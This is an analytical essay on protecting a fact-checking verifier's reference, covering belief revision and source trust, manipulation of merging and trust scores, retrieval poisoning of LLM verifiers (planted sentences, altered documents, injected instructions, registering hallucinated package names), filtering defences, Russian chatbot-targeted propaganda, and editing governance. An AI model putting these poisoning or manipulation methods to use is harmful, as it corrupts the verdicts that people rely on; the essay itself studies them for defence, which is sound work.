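The hospital reports, "D is licensed and in stock." Only one state fits this report, and it is in the first cell. Widening the report adds the cell's other state, "unlicensed and in stock", which leaves only the claim "D is in stock". If the reference previously listed D as unlicensed and out of stock, it will now normally list D as unlicensed and in stock.

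If a source's partition has just one cell, its reports change nothing. If every state has its own cell, the result is ordinary revision, so accepting the success postulate means trusting a source about everything.

Under a partition, maintainers who take a source's word for φ must also take its word for "not φ", which is sometimes a mistake. In Hunter and Booth's example, one zookeeper watches a sick animal on the first day and another watches it on the second. The second keeper can know that the animal has eaten, but not that it hasn't, because it may have eaten on the first day. Hunter and Booth therefore replace the partition with a list of sentences on which each source is trustworthy, and revise beliefs using the strongest listed sentence that follows from the report.

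If both keepers say together that the animal has not eaten, their manager should believe them. The model doesn't produce this result, because it forms a group's list by pooling the members' lists, and "the animal has not eaten" is on neither keeper's list. Hunter and Booth accept that joint trust needs further conditions. A verifier whose reference combines partial inspections by several people would have the same problem.

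### How a trusted source can mislead

Booth and Hunter prove that a source can sometimes get a claim accepted only by reporting something else. In their example, a lamp is bright with two working batteries, dim with one and off with none. Two people, here called Ann and Bob, each supplied one battery. Ann believes hers works, and only Bob sees the lamp. She trusts him to tell bright, dim and off apart, so the possibilities fall into three cells: "both work", "exactly one works" and "neither works".

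If Bob says that his battery works, his report is consistent with the first two cells, so Ann learns only that at least one battery works, which she already believed. If he says that both work, his report is consistent with only the first cell, and she accepts all of it, including the part about his battery. So if the lamp was dim and Bob wants credit for his battery, he has an incentive to say the lamp was bright.

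In this model, if reporting φ fails to get φ accepted, reporting a weaker claim such as "φ or ψ" fails too. Booth and Hunter consider the manipulation neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone's judgement means accepting what follows from it. That view seems too relaxed for a reference that people have reasons to corrupt.

The hospital can use the same trick. Suppose the reference lists D as unlicensed and out of stock, but ranks "licensed and in stock" as more plausible than "unlicensed and in stock", because hospitals rarely stock unlicensed drugs. If the hospital reports that D is licensed, nothing changes, because the report is compatible with both cells of the partition, in stock and out of stock. If it reports that D is in stock, revision selects the most plausible state in the in-stock cell, so the reference now lists D as licensed. The partition limits what the hospital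 can assert, but not what the reference infers from it. Stored justifications would help here because they would show that the licence record is based on a hospital's report, and the maintainers could reject any such record.

### When merging rewards a lie

Merging combines several sources, so one source can try to shift the result by misreporting its view. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2011) illustrates this with three friends planning a holiday. Each plan has three features: whether it is long, whether it includes the seaside and whether it includes the mountains. For each plan, the merge counts how many features would have to change for each friend to accept it, adds up the counts and keeps the plans with the lowest total.

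Marie would accept staying at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both places. She lies by leaving out the long trip.

| Plan | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Total if honest | Total if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, seaside and mountains | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

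If Marie is honest, three plans tie, including the long seaside trip she doesn't want. Lying eliminates that trip and leaves only two plans, both of which she likes. The arithmetic is the same when the rows are possible states of the world and Marie is a source that wants its beliefs to prevail. Like Bob, she gains by claiming more than she believes.

Whether such a lie helps the source depends on the merging rule. It never helps under the rule that counts how many sources each state contradicts. An honest report already counts against every state the source rejects and against none that it accepts, so a lie can only help states the source rejects or hurt states it accepts. But the rule that minimises the largest gap in milligrams is easy to exploit. It merged the regulator's 40 mg and the wholesaler's 20 mg into 30 mg, and the wholesaler could lower the result to 20 mg by listing 0 mg.

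Everaere and colleagues compare this with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no voting procedure meeting certain sensible requirements can rule out manipulation. They also note that an ordinary database has no preferences about the merged result, so the problem arises only when a source has goals. A liar can still manipulate a count by reporting under several names.

### News that can be only partly true

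Reports of change need limits too, because some changes are impossible. Fermé, Konieczny and colleagues (2023), in *Credible Models of Belief Update*, give each world w a set C_w of worlds that it could credibly turn into. If none of these fits the news, one version of their theory drops w and another keeps w as it was. Aravanis and Koutras add a function f_w that weakens the news separately for each world:

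[K⋄φ] = the union, over every w in [K], of the ≤w-first worlds in C_w where f_w(φ) is true.

If w has a credible successor in which φ is entirely true, f_w must leave φ unchanged.

In the example of the robot and the cup, the cup could start in one of three states: on the table, full and intact; on the floor, empty and intact; or on the floor, empty and broken. The news is that the cup is now on the table and full. All four methods agree about the two states where the cup is intact and differ only on the third.

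| Method | What becomes of the broken cup | What the reference supports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard update | On the table, full and broken, which is impossible | The cup is on the table and full. |
| Drop the state | Nothing, because the state has no successor | The cup is on the table, full and intact. |
| Keep the old state | On the floor, empty and broken | The cup is full if it is intact. |
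| Selective update | On the table, empty and broken | The cup is on the table, and it is full if it is intact. |

Whether to drop or keep the state depends on the kind of news. Fermé and colleagues recommend dropping it when somebody has seen the result. For example, if a reliable friend saw a full cup, the cup cannot have been broken. They recommend keeping the old state when the news is an instruction that may have failed. If dropping leaves no states, they take the contradiction as a sign that the earlier beliefs were wrong and need revising.

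Regulators issue instructions as well as observations. Suppose a regulator orders pharmacies to take a batch off sale and send it back, but one pharmacy may already have destroyed its stock. Selective update records that the batch is off sale at that pharmacy, and that the pharmacy sent its stock back if it still had any.

However, the conditions on f_w do not guarantee this sensible result. They also allow the news to be weakened to "the cup is on the table and full, or nothing has changed", which leaves the broken cup on the floor. Aravanis and Koutras get the sensible result by treating "on the table" and "full" as separate parts of the message. For a reference, somebody has to decide how to divide each notice into parts and which changes are possible.

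### Learning whom to trust

The models so far take the maintainers' trust in each source as given. Hunter, in *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, lets it change with the source's record. Each source has a whole-number score T, where lower means more trusted, and the reference believes sources with a score of zero or below. When a report agrees with a later observation, the score falls by a fixed amount s. When a report conflicts with one, the score rises by a fixed amount w. After a agreements and c conflicts, the score is

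T − as + cw.

In Hunter's example, Alma tells an investigator that somebody forced a door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan then denies both. The investigator trusts Juan, whose score is −1, but not Alma, whose score is 1. The investigator then sees a crowbar. With s and w both set to 2, Juan's score rises to 1 and Alma's falls to −1, so the investigator now believes Alma's earlier report, including the part about the door. The maintainers of a reference can reverse a decision in this way only if they keep the reports they reject.

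If Juan's score starts at −3, it rises only to −1 and he stays trusted. The investigator then accepts Alma's report, Juan's later report and the observation, in that order, and concludes that there is a crowbar but that nobody forced the door. The investigator still believes Juan about the door, although he was wrong about the crowbar. In a stricter variant, the investigator discards any report that contradicts the observation, no matter how trusted its source is.

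A patient liar can use such a reputation deliberately. Starting from zero, a source that has made a true reports can afford as/w lies before it loses trust. If s is 1 and w is 10, a hundred true reports pay for ten lies. Hunter also proves that any source, however distrusted, becomes trusted after enough agreements. The real position is worse than the formula suggests, for three reasons:

- Only lies that an observation contradicts count. A source can be truthful about facts that people check and lie about the rest.
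- Every report counts equally, so a hundred correct stock levels can pay for one false dose.
- A report counts as an agreement if it is merely consistent with the observation, so irrelevant remarks earn trust. Hunter's software requires the observation to imply the report, but a truism still passes.

One defence is to cap the trust a source can accumulate. If no score may fall below 1 − w, a single exposed lie always raises the source's score above zero and expels it. But the cap also expels an honest source after one mistake, and it does not stop the first lie. Keeping a separate score for each subject seems more useful, because a hospital that reports its stock levels accurately would then gain no trust about doses. Hunter also suggests a variant in which highly trusted sources lose very little trust for an error. This would protect a reliable source that makes an unlucky mistake, but it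 would also protect a liar who first builds up trust with accurate reports.

### Who checks the list of sources

An obvious objection is that all these methods only move the problem to a second reference. The credible set, the partitions and the trust scores can be wrong, stale or forged, just like the first reference. Someone else can take over a regulator's web address, or a hospital can gain a licensing role that its partition doesn't reflect. If checking the second reference requires a third, the third will need checking too, and so on without end.

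The objection is right that something must go unchecked. Hunter's scores depend on observations that the investigator accepts without question, and Booth and Hunter let an agent trust its own observations completely. Both models therefore keep the success postulate, but apply it to observations instead of reports. However, a verifier seldom observes the facts directly. When it reads a limit on the regulator's website, it observes a web page, so a forger who controls the page can decide what the verifier sees.

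The regress does less harm than it seems to, because the second reference can be much smaller and change less often. If 100,000 records come from 50 sources, people can check the list of sources by hand even though they could never check all the records. They should check it carefully, since one bad entry can let in any number of false records. When choosing institutions for the list, they should consider who has the authority to settle a fact as well as who tends to be right.

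The list also needs protection from the reports it is used to judge. Booth and Hunter allow a source's partition to depend on the current belief set. If the reference stores "this hospital may grant licences" as an ordinary record, the hospital could expand what it is trusted to report by getting that record accepted. It is safer to store the list separately and let no source change its own entry.

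### When limits protect an old error

The other main objection is that credibility limits favour whatever is already in the reference. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* gives a common condition on C under which every sentence in a consistent belief set counts as credible, but a report that contradicts one of those sentences may not. Suppose the maintainers try to catch typing errors by rejecting any new limit that differs from the stored one by more than a factor of three. If a clerk has already typed 400 mg instead of 40 mg, the maintainers will reject the correct figure every time somebody reports it. Similarly, maintainers who kept the Exponential Time Hypothesis in a protected core would have rejected the algorithm that refuted it in October 2026.

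This objection seems to me the stronger of the two, because the error and the rule that protects it can both look reasonable.

Booth and Varzinczak (2026) offer a partial answer in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*. A report that isn't believed at first can become believable with an explanation. Someone told that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles may put the claim on hold, then accept it after learning that the King visited a local school. In ordinary credibility-limited revision, if a story is credible, each part of it must be credible too. Booth and Varzinczak drop that requirement, so a claim that isn't credible alone can be credible with its explanation. A reference could then reject "the limit for D is 4 mg" but accept "the limit is 4 mg because the new tablets are ten times as strong".

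However, forgers can also write explanations. An explanation should make a report more credible only if it comes from a source the maintainers trust on that point or they can check it separately.

Two-level revision is another option. A correct report of middling credibility would remove the mistyped 400 mg, and the verifier would return "not enough information" until somebody confirmed the right figure. For a dose, that is much better than supporting the wrong figure. But the same rule lets a source that nobody fully believes delete correct records, so an attacker could make the verifier return "not enough information" for claims it should support.

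An easier precaution is to store each rejected report with the record that blocked it. If the maintainers later withdraw that record, they will know which reports to reconsider. This doesn't help if nobody suspects that the record is wrong, so the maintainers could also have a person review any record that several independent sources contradict with the same value, even if no single report meets the threshold for acceptance.

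## Deliberate corruption of the reference

Poisoning means deliberately placing or altering material in a reference so that the verifier gives wrong verdicts. Credibility limits keep out a forged notice only if the maintainers distrust its source or find its content hard to believe. A careful forger writes a plausible notice that appears to come from a source the maintainers trust, and some attackers don't need to send a notice.

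Suppose the recorded limit for drug D has changed from 40 mg to 60 mg. The record looks the same in each of the following four cases. A clerk may have misread a leaflet, which is an honest error. A visitor may have changed the number for fun, which is vandalism because it is deliberate but not meant to affect a verdict. The manufacturer may sincerely believe that 60 mg is safe when the regulator does not, which is a genuine dispute. Finally, somebody may want the verifier to pass an unsafe dose, and only this case is poisoning.

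Clerical errors can fall anywhere in the reference and seldom return once corrected, whereas an attacker picks the records that matter most, chooses plausible values, and tries another route when the maintainers close the first. A reference's ordinary error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be under attack. An attacker can also change verdicts by deleting true records, without adding any false ones.

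### What an attacker can control

Attackers differ in what they can change, and a defence against one kind of access may do nothing about another.

| What the attacker controls | Example | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| New documents | Web pages that give a false limit for drug D | The search returns them alongside genuine records |
| Existing records | r1 itself, with a new number | The false value inherits r1's reputation |
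| The moment before a snapshot | The same edit, just before somebody copies the reference | Editors correct the original but not the copy |
| A source | A clinic's old web address, under a new owner | The address is still on the list of trusted sources |
| The world | A software package with a name that models tend to invent | The record is true |

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on evidence by whether they affect the content of a document, the collection that holds it, or the search that finds it. An attack on the search can succeed without any false record. If enough irrelevant pages about drug D outrank r1, the verifier never reads r1.

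If volunteers reverse a false edit within an hour, few readers of the live page will see it, but a snapshot of the reference taken during that hour will keep the false value until the next snapshot, perhaps for months. Holding new edits for review before they enter a snapshot would block this route. An attacker can also take over a source, sometimes simply by registering a web address that its owner has let lapse. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could use these two methods to get material into widely used collections, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for under $60.

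Attacks that change the world leave no error in the reference. Programmers build software from packages downloaded from public registries. Language models that write code sometimes name a package that does not exist, and a verifier can catch this by looking up the name in the registry. But if models tend to invent the same name, an attacker can register it and publish harmful code under it. The verifier then correctly returns "supported" for the claim that the package exists. The new registry entry is an update, not a revision, so an earlier verdict of "refuted" was right for its date.

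The verifier checks that the package exists, but the programmer needs to know that it is safe and does the job. Existence was a fair substitute only while nobody had a reason to create the missing package. A verifier should check something that an attacker cannot easily make true, such as whether established projects have relied on the package for years. The same weakness affects any claim that an outsider can make true for a small fee, such as the existence of a company or website with a certain name. Drug limits are safer in this respect, because only the regulator can change them.

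### Poisoning the evidence a verifier learns from

Qazi and colleagues tested the simplest kind of access, the ability to add documents. They used two sets of claims with evidence sentences from web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, about 248,000 evidence sentences and three labels. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, about 627,000 evidence sentences and six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". For each training claim, a language model wrote five fluent sentences that pointed to a wrong label. The added sentences made up 3.1 per cent of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4 per cent of the LIAR-RAW evidence.

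The verifier searches for the sentences most similar to a claim, and a small classifier then reads them and picks a label. The researchers scored it with F1, which for a single label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the labels the verifier assigns that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of claims deserving a label that get it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The table gives the fall in F1 as a percentage of the score without poisoning. Each cell has two figures because the researchers tried two search models.

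| Sentences read per claim | Fall on RAWFC | Fall on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9% and 15.2% | 11.9% and 24.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% and 4.6% | 30.0% and 40.3% |
| 10 | 8.0% and 12.3% | 39.0% and 46.9% |

The largest fall in F1 was 46.9 per cent, from 0.280 to 0.148. The verifier was already weak before the poisoning, and afterwards it was useless, since random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. On LIAR-RAW, reading more evidence made the damage worse because it brought in more planted sentences. In the worst case, these sentences filled 35.2 per cent of the search results, though they made up only 7.4 per cent of the collection.

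All the figures in the table come from single runs. Qazi and colleagues ran each test five times when they compared defences. The average falls on LIAR-RAW were 48 and 50 per cent, so the large effect there is reliable. On RAWFC the average falls were about 7 per cent, little more than the variation between runs.

A more important limit is that the researchers contaminated only the training evidence and tested the verifier on clean evidence. They therefore measured how badly a classifier learns to read from misleading examples, not what a planted record does when the verifier relies on it for a verdict. If a claim labelled "true" is paired with several sentences that deny it, the classifier may learn that a denial is no reason to answer "false", and then misread a sound reference. This damage is harder to undo, because maintainers who find a planted record can withdraw it and use stored reasons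 to recheck the verdicts that cited it, but a classifier that learned from it needs retraining.

### Filtering out the sentences that don't fit

Several defences look for planted text among the search results before the verifier reads them. Their designers mostly tested them against older, crude attacks, in which a program optimised the text for the search engine until it read as gibberish. Fluent sentences on the right topic are much harder to spot. A defence called RAGDefender had a reported detection rate of 94 per cent against the older attacks but removed only 27 to 38 per cent of the fluent planted sentences. In one RAWFC test, the verifier scored lower with RAGDefender than with no defence, because RAGDefender discarded too much genuine evidence.

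Qazi and colleagues propose a filter of their own, GLAD, which retrieves 20 sentences and discards the 10 most suspicious. It works as follows:

1. It calculates each sentence's average similarity to the other 19, using the embeddings from the search. A planted sentence has to resemble the claim to be found at all, but it contradicts the genuine evidence and so should resemble that less. The lower the average, the higher the suspicion.
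2. It sorts the 20 sentences into three groups by the words and word pairs they share, and assumes that the largest group is genuine. Suspicion rises with a sentence's distance from the centre of that group (weighted 0.6) and with the smallness of its own group (weighted 0.4).
3. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them and keeps the 10 sentences with the lowest result.

The table shows the share of planted sentences that each method removed across both datasets, and how much of the lost F1 each method regained on LIAR-RAW. F1 fell too little on RAWFC for the regained share to mean much.

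| Defence | Planted sentences removed | Lost F1 regained on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | 3–8% |
| TrustRAG, which discards the smaller of two clusters | 54–72% | 47–70% |
| GLAD, similarity score only | 57–78% | 45–54% |
| GLAD, vocabulary score only | 17–27% | 4–14% |
| GLAD, both scores | 70–86% | 73–80% |

A filter that discarded 10 of the 20 sentences at random would remove half of the planted ones on average, so removing 70 to 86 per cent is a moderate gain. The vocabulary score alone did worse than chance, so it must have kept planted sentences more often than genuine ones, yet adding it to the similarity score helped. When there was no attack, the filter changed F1 by at most 0.012, so maintainers could leave it on permanently.

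The researchers point out that one model wrote all the planted sentences and that their attacker did not know about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence. The design also has two other weaknesses. Similarity search barely distinguishes "40 mg" from "20 mg", so a genuine page with one altered number would probably pass the filter. And GLAD treats whatever most of the sentences have in common as genuine, so if planted sentences outnumber the rest, it will tend to discard the genuine ones.

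### Poisoned evidence at the moment of the verdict

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave each verifier three documents to check each claim against, and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The benchmark has 638 claims, on subjects from medicine to celebrity gossip, and uses six labels. The researchers tested four verification methods, each with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. The table gives the average accuracy of these eight combinations, in per cent.

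| Kind of poisoned document | None of three | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, misleading text | 51 | 38 | 28 | 12 |
| Text written to produce a chosen wrong label | 51 | 32 | 28 | 12 |
| Genuine document with key facts altered | 51 | 28 | 21 | 9 |
| Document containing instructions to the verifier | 51 | 41 | 33 | 15 |

Altering key facts in genuine documents did the most harm, and more than half of that harm came from altering the first document. Having two unaltered documents out of three did not protect the verifier, partly because a document often settles only part of a claim, so altering one removes information as well as adding a falsehood. The scoring also exaggerates the damage, because it counts "mostly true" as wrong when the right label is "true". In the worst case, GPT-5.4 used a method that builds an argument for each side and then judges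 between them. One altered document cut its accuracy from 52 to 9 per cent, but a score that gives partial credit for neighbouring labels fell only from 83 to 61.

Resistance to one attack did not carry over to others. When all three documents contained instructions, GPT-5.4 was right 43 per cent of the time with STEEL, a method that assesses evidence in stages, and 2 per cent of the time with a single direct judgement. STEEL's accuracy on clean evidence was 54 per cent. When all three documents had altered facts instead, accuracy was 6 per cent with STEEL and 18 per cent with a direct judgement. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences between methods mean little, but these differences are not small.

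Research on defences lags behind research on attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counted 53 published attacks and found defences against only 13. Attacks that tamper with evidence also numbered 13, and two of them had a defence. One of those two adds irrelevant articles and the other deletes details from genuine evidence, so none of the counted defences dealt with fabricated evidence. GLAD came later and fills part of that gap. The paper also describes an attack that adds fabricated articles. It was especially effective on claims that the genuine evidence could not settle, because nothing genuine contradicted the fabricated articles and they decided the verdict.

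### Propaganda or gaps in coverage

That weakness is central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. Researchers disagree over whether state-run sites deliberately corrupt chatbots' answers or merely appear in them when nobody else has written about a subject.

An audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, drew wide attention to deliberate corruption in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18 per cent.

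There is good evidence that AI systems are being targeted deliberately. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) cites a report by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, which concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems, not human readers. In June 2026 Bloomberg described 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents, summarised in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), set out plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three of the sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

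The opposing view is that the plans have achieved little. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim. All 34 answers citing Pravda came from ten narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none from the three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite such sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for choosing obscure ones.

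Three broad questions are very few. If Pravda citations had been spread evenly over the 13 questions, about eight would have come from those three, and changing two or three questions might have changed the result. A larger problem is that the two explanations are compatible. An attacker could flood the web on purpose and succeed only where there is a gap in coverage, because a search there finds nothing else. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, likewise argues that the findings do not contradict each other. Alyukov and colleagues tested whether the flooding had changed chatbots' answers in general, and on their evidence it had not. They accept that somebody could create a gap deliberately.

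When an event is invented, there is already a gap in mainstream coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which no mainstream outlet covered because it had not happened. When asked about it, Mistral Large once answered, with no caveat, that Russia had taken the town, and its answers to eight repetitions of the question fell into four different categories.

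Later audits used different models, questions and definitions of failure, so their results do not form a trend. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured citations instead of errors. Of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, 18 per cent cited Russian state-attributed sources, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for those that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports an audit by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions.

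| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda claims, some of them widely debunked | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three states | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
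| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |

The highest rate, 70 per cent, comes from GDI's audit, which looked only for gaps. This fits the coverage explanation, but GDI had no comparison group of well-covered claims, and its figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 20 per cent. In NPR's comparison, the chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context.

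There is therefore strong evidence of intent, but only weak evidence that flooding changes answers outside the gaps. That is only partly reassuring for a verifier that uses the open web as its reference, because gaps are common. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) warns that reliable Icelandic material on many questions about a contested referendum is scarce or absent. Gaps can also be temporary. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused a Senate candidate of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods.

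Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. Reliable articles can fill an accidental gap, but an attacker can invent events faster than journalists can deny them. Blocking known sites is not enough either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers that drew on those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34, but the number that agreed with the false claim stayed about the same (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

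### How many sources a majority vote needs

A common defence is to consult several sources and accept what most of them report. Suppose n sources each give a limit for drug D, and the verifier accepts a value if more than half of them agree on it. The regulator has just lowered the limit from 40 mg to 20 mg. An attacker controls t of the sources, and s others are stale. The remaining n − t − s correctly give 20 mg.

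The attacker does best by repeating the old value, because the stale sources then vote the same way. That makes t + s votes for 40 mg. The correct value wins only if

n − t − s > t + s

which means that n must be greater than 2(t + s). Since n is a whole number,

n ≥ 2(t + s) + 1

If n equals 2(t + s), the vote is tied and the verifier can answer "not enough information". If n is smaller, the verifier supports the old dose.

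The bound treats a stale source exactly like a corrupted one, so staleness uses up protection against attack. With nine sources, t + s can be at most four:

| Stale sources among nine | Corrupted sources the vote can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

Just after a change, nearly every source is stale, so the vote is wrong even without an attack. An attacker can make this period last longer. Suppose each honest source takes 60 days on average to record a change, at random and independently of the others. The first of m such sources to update then takes 60/m days on average. With nine honest sources, the new value gets the five votes it needs after an average of 60/9 + 60/8 + 60/7 + 60/6 + 60/5 days, or about 45. If an attacker keeps two sources at the old value, five of the other seven must catch up, which takes about 66 days on average. If the attacker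 keeps four there, all five of the others must catch up, which takes about 137 days. The attacker doesn't have to invent a value, so each corrupted source just looks slow to update.

Requiring more sources to agree does not remove the bound. If the verifier requires q matching sources, q must be greater than t + s to reject the old value and no greater than n − t − s to accept the new one. Both conditions can hold only when n ≥ 2(t + s) + 1. With fewer sources, the maintainers can still set q high enough to reject the old value, but the verifier will sometimes answer "not enough information" when the new value is available.

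### When sources copy one another

The bound assumes that an attacker has to corrupt each source separately. Suppose one of the nine sources is a wholesaler's catalogue and four others copy their figures from it. An attacker who corrupts the wholesaler's catalogue changes five votes, and the false value wins by five to four. If we count only the source the attacker touched, t is 1 and three sources should have been enough. The same thing would happen without an attack if the wholesaler were late updating its catalogue, since all five sources would be out of date together.

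The correct value wins only if the corrupted and stale origins together supply fewer than half of the votes, and a single popular origin may supply more than half. An attacker can also manufacture votes. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the Pravda network as about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and officials while appearing independent. If each website counts as one vote, a single ministry statement could receive about 150 votes.

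Giving each origin one vote restores the bound, with n now counting origins instead of catalogues. The nine catalogues have five origins, because the wholesaler and its four copiers count as one, so the vote can tolerate two origins that are corrupted or stale.

The origins are hard to find. The GPE benchmark links its 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers and tries to treat different names and addresses of one publisher as a single source, but a network that hides its ownership would still be counted as many publishers. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, so the publisher's name didn't show the origin. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared facts. Independent catalogues will agree on a correct limit, but two with the same odd typing error probably copied it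 from the same place.

Language models can sometimes trace a claim to its origin themselves. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. A verifier that counted those reports as one source would return "not enough information".

A vote among catalogues is the wrong way to determine drug D's limit, because the regulator sets it. Nine catalogues that agree are no more reliable than the regulator's own register, and less reliable if they copied it last year. Votes are most useful when no source has the authority to settle the matter, as with a village near a front line, but the few reports from such a place often come from the same source.

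## Who may change the reference, and how quickly

A forger has to get a false record accepted, so the safety of a reference depends partly on who can change it. Five powers matter: proposing a change, approving it, reversing it, appealing a decision and inspecting the log of past changes. Suppose a pharmacist proposes lowering the recorded limit for drug D from 40 mg to 20 mg. A reviewer approves the change, and another editor later reverses it. The pharmacist can then appeal to somebody who took no part in that decision, and anyone who doubts an old verdict can check the log to see what the reference contained on the day of the verdict.

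The table compares four ways of distributing these powers.

| Power | Wikipedia and Wikidata | Official register | Grokipedia | Verifier that rewrites its own reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Almost anybody | Usually the people it regulates, and its own staff | Registered users and the Grok model | Any website the search finds |
| Approve | Nobody beforehand, on most pages | The authority | Grok | The verifier |
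| Reverse | Any editor, on most pages | The authority or a court | Grok or its owner | The verifier |
| Appeal | Other editors, then administrators | Often a tribunal or court | No separate body | None, unless the operator adds one |
| Inspect the log | Everybody | Varies | Everybody, but old entries have changed | The operator |

### Open editing with review

On most Wikipedia pages an edit appears at once and other editors check it afterwards. If people keep vandalising a page, administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can restrict it. Wikipedia's protection policy sets out the levels of restriction for the English edition. Under "pending changes", anybody can edit, but most readers see a newcomer's edit only after a reviewer accepts it, typically within several hours. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. A stricter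 level, covering about 17,000 pages, requires 30 days and 500 edits. Only administrators can edit a fully protected page. Anybody may ask for protection or its removal, and a public log lists the decisions.

These rules suit an open encyclopaedia better than a verifier. Administrators normally may not protect a page before trouble starts, so an article on drug D would stay open until someone attacked it. According to the policy, reviewers of pending changes also have difficulty detecting plausible misinformation, which is what a careful forger writes. The policy recommends semi-protection for pages at risk of this, but an attacker can get past it by making ten harmless edits and waiting four days.

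Both people and bots can edit Wikidata, and editors later remove or deprecate many statements. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared weekly copies of the database going back to October 2014. It found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored, and another 10 million that they had marked as deprecated but kept. The first figure overstates the number of errors, because it includes rewordings such as a full stop added after a person's initial.

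Open editing lets many people find and fix mistakes, and lets everyone see who changed what. It can be slow on obscure subjects, as Wikidata's lag behind Wikipedia suggests. It fails worse when the people who can block other editors share a political aim.

### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

In 2003, volunteers began setting up separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions of Wikipedia alongside the existing Serbo-Croatian one, although speakers of each can read the others. By about 2007, editors were complaining about the Croatian edition. In September 2013, a national newspaper reported the problem on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told students to avoid the site. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime in the Second World War, called it a "collection camp" and a labour camp and played down the number of victims. Administrators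 blocked editors who tried to remove such bias.

The remedy came seven years later. In November 2020, volunteers from across the Wikimedia projects held a discussion and banned an administrator known as Kubura, who had used about eighty false accounts, from every project. Other members of the group lost their administrative powers in March 2021. Meanwhile, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, had hired an anonymous outside expert to investigate.

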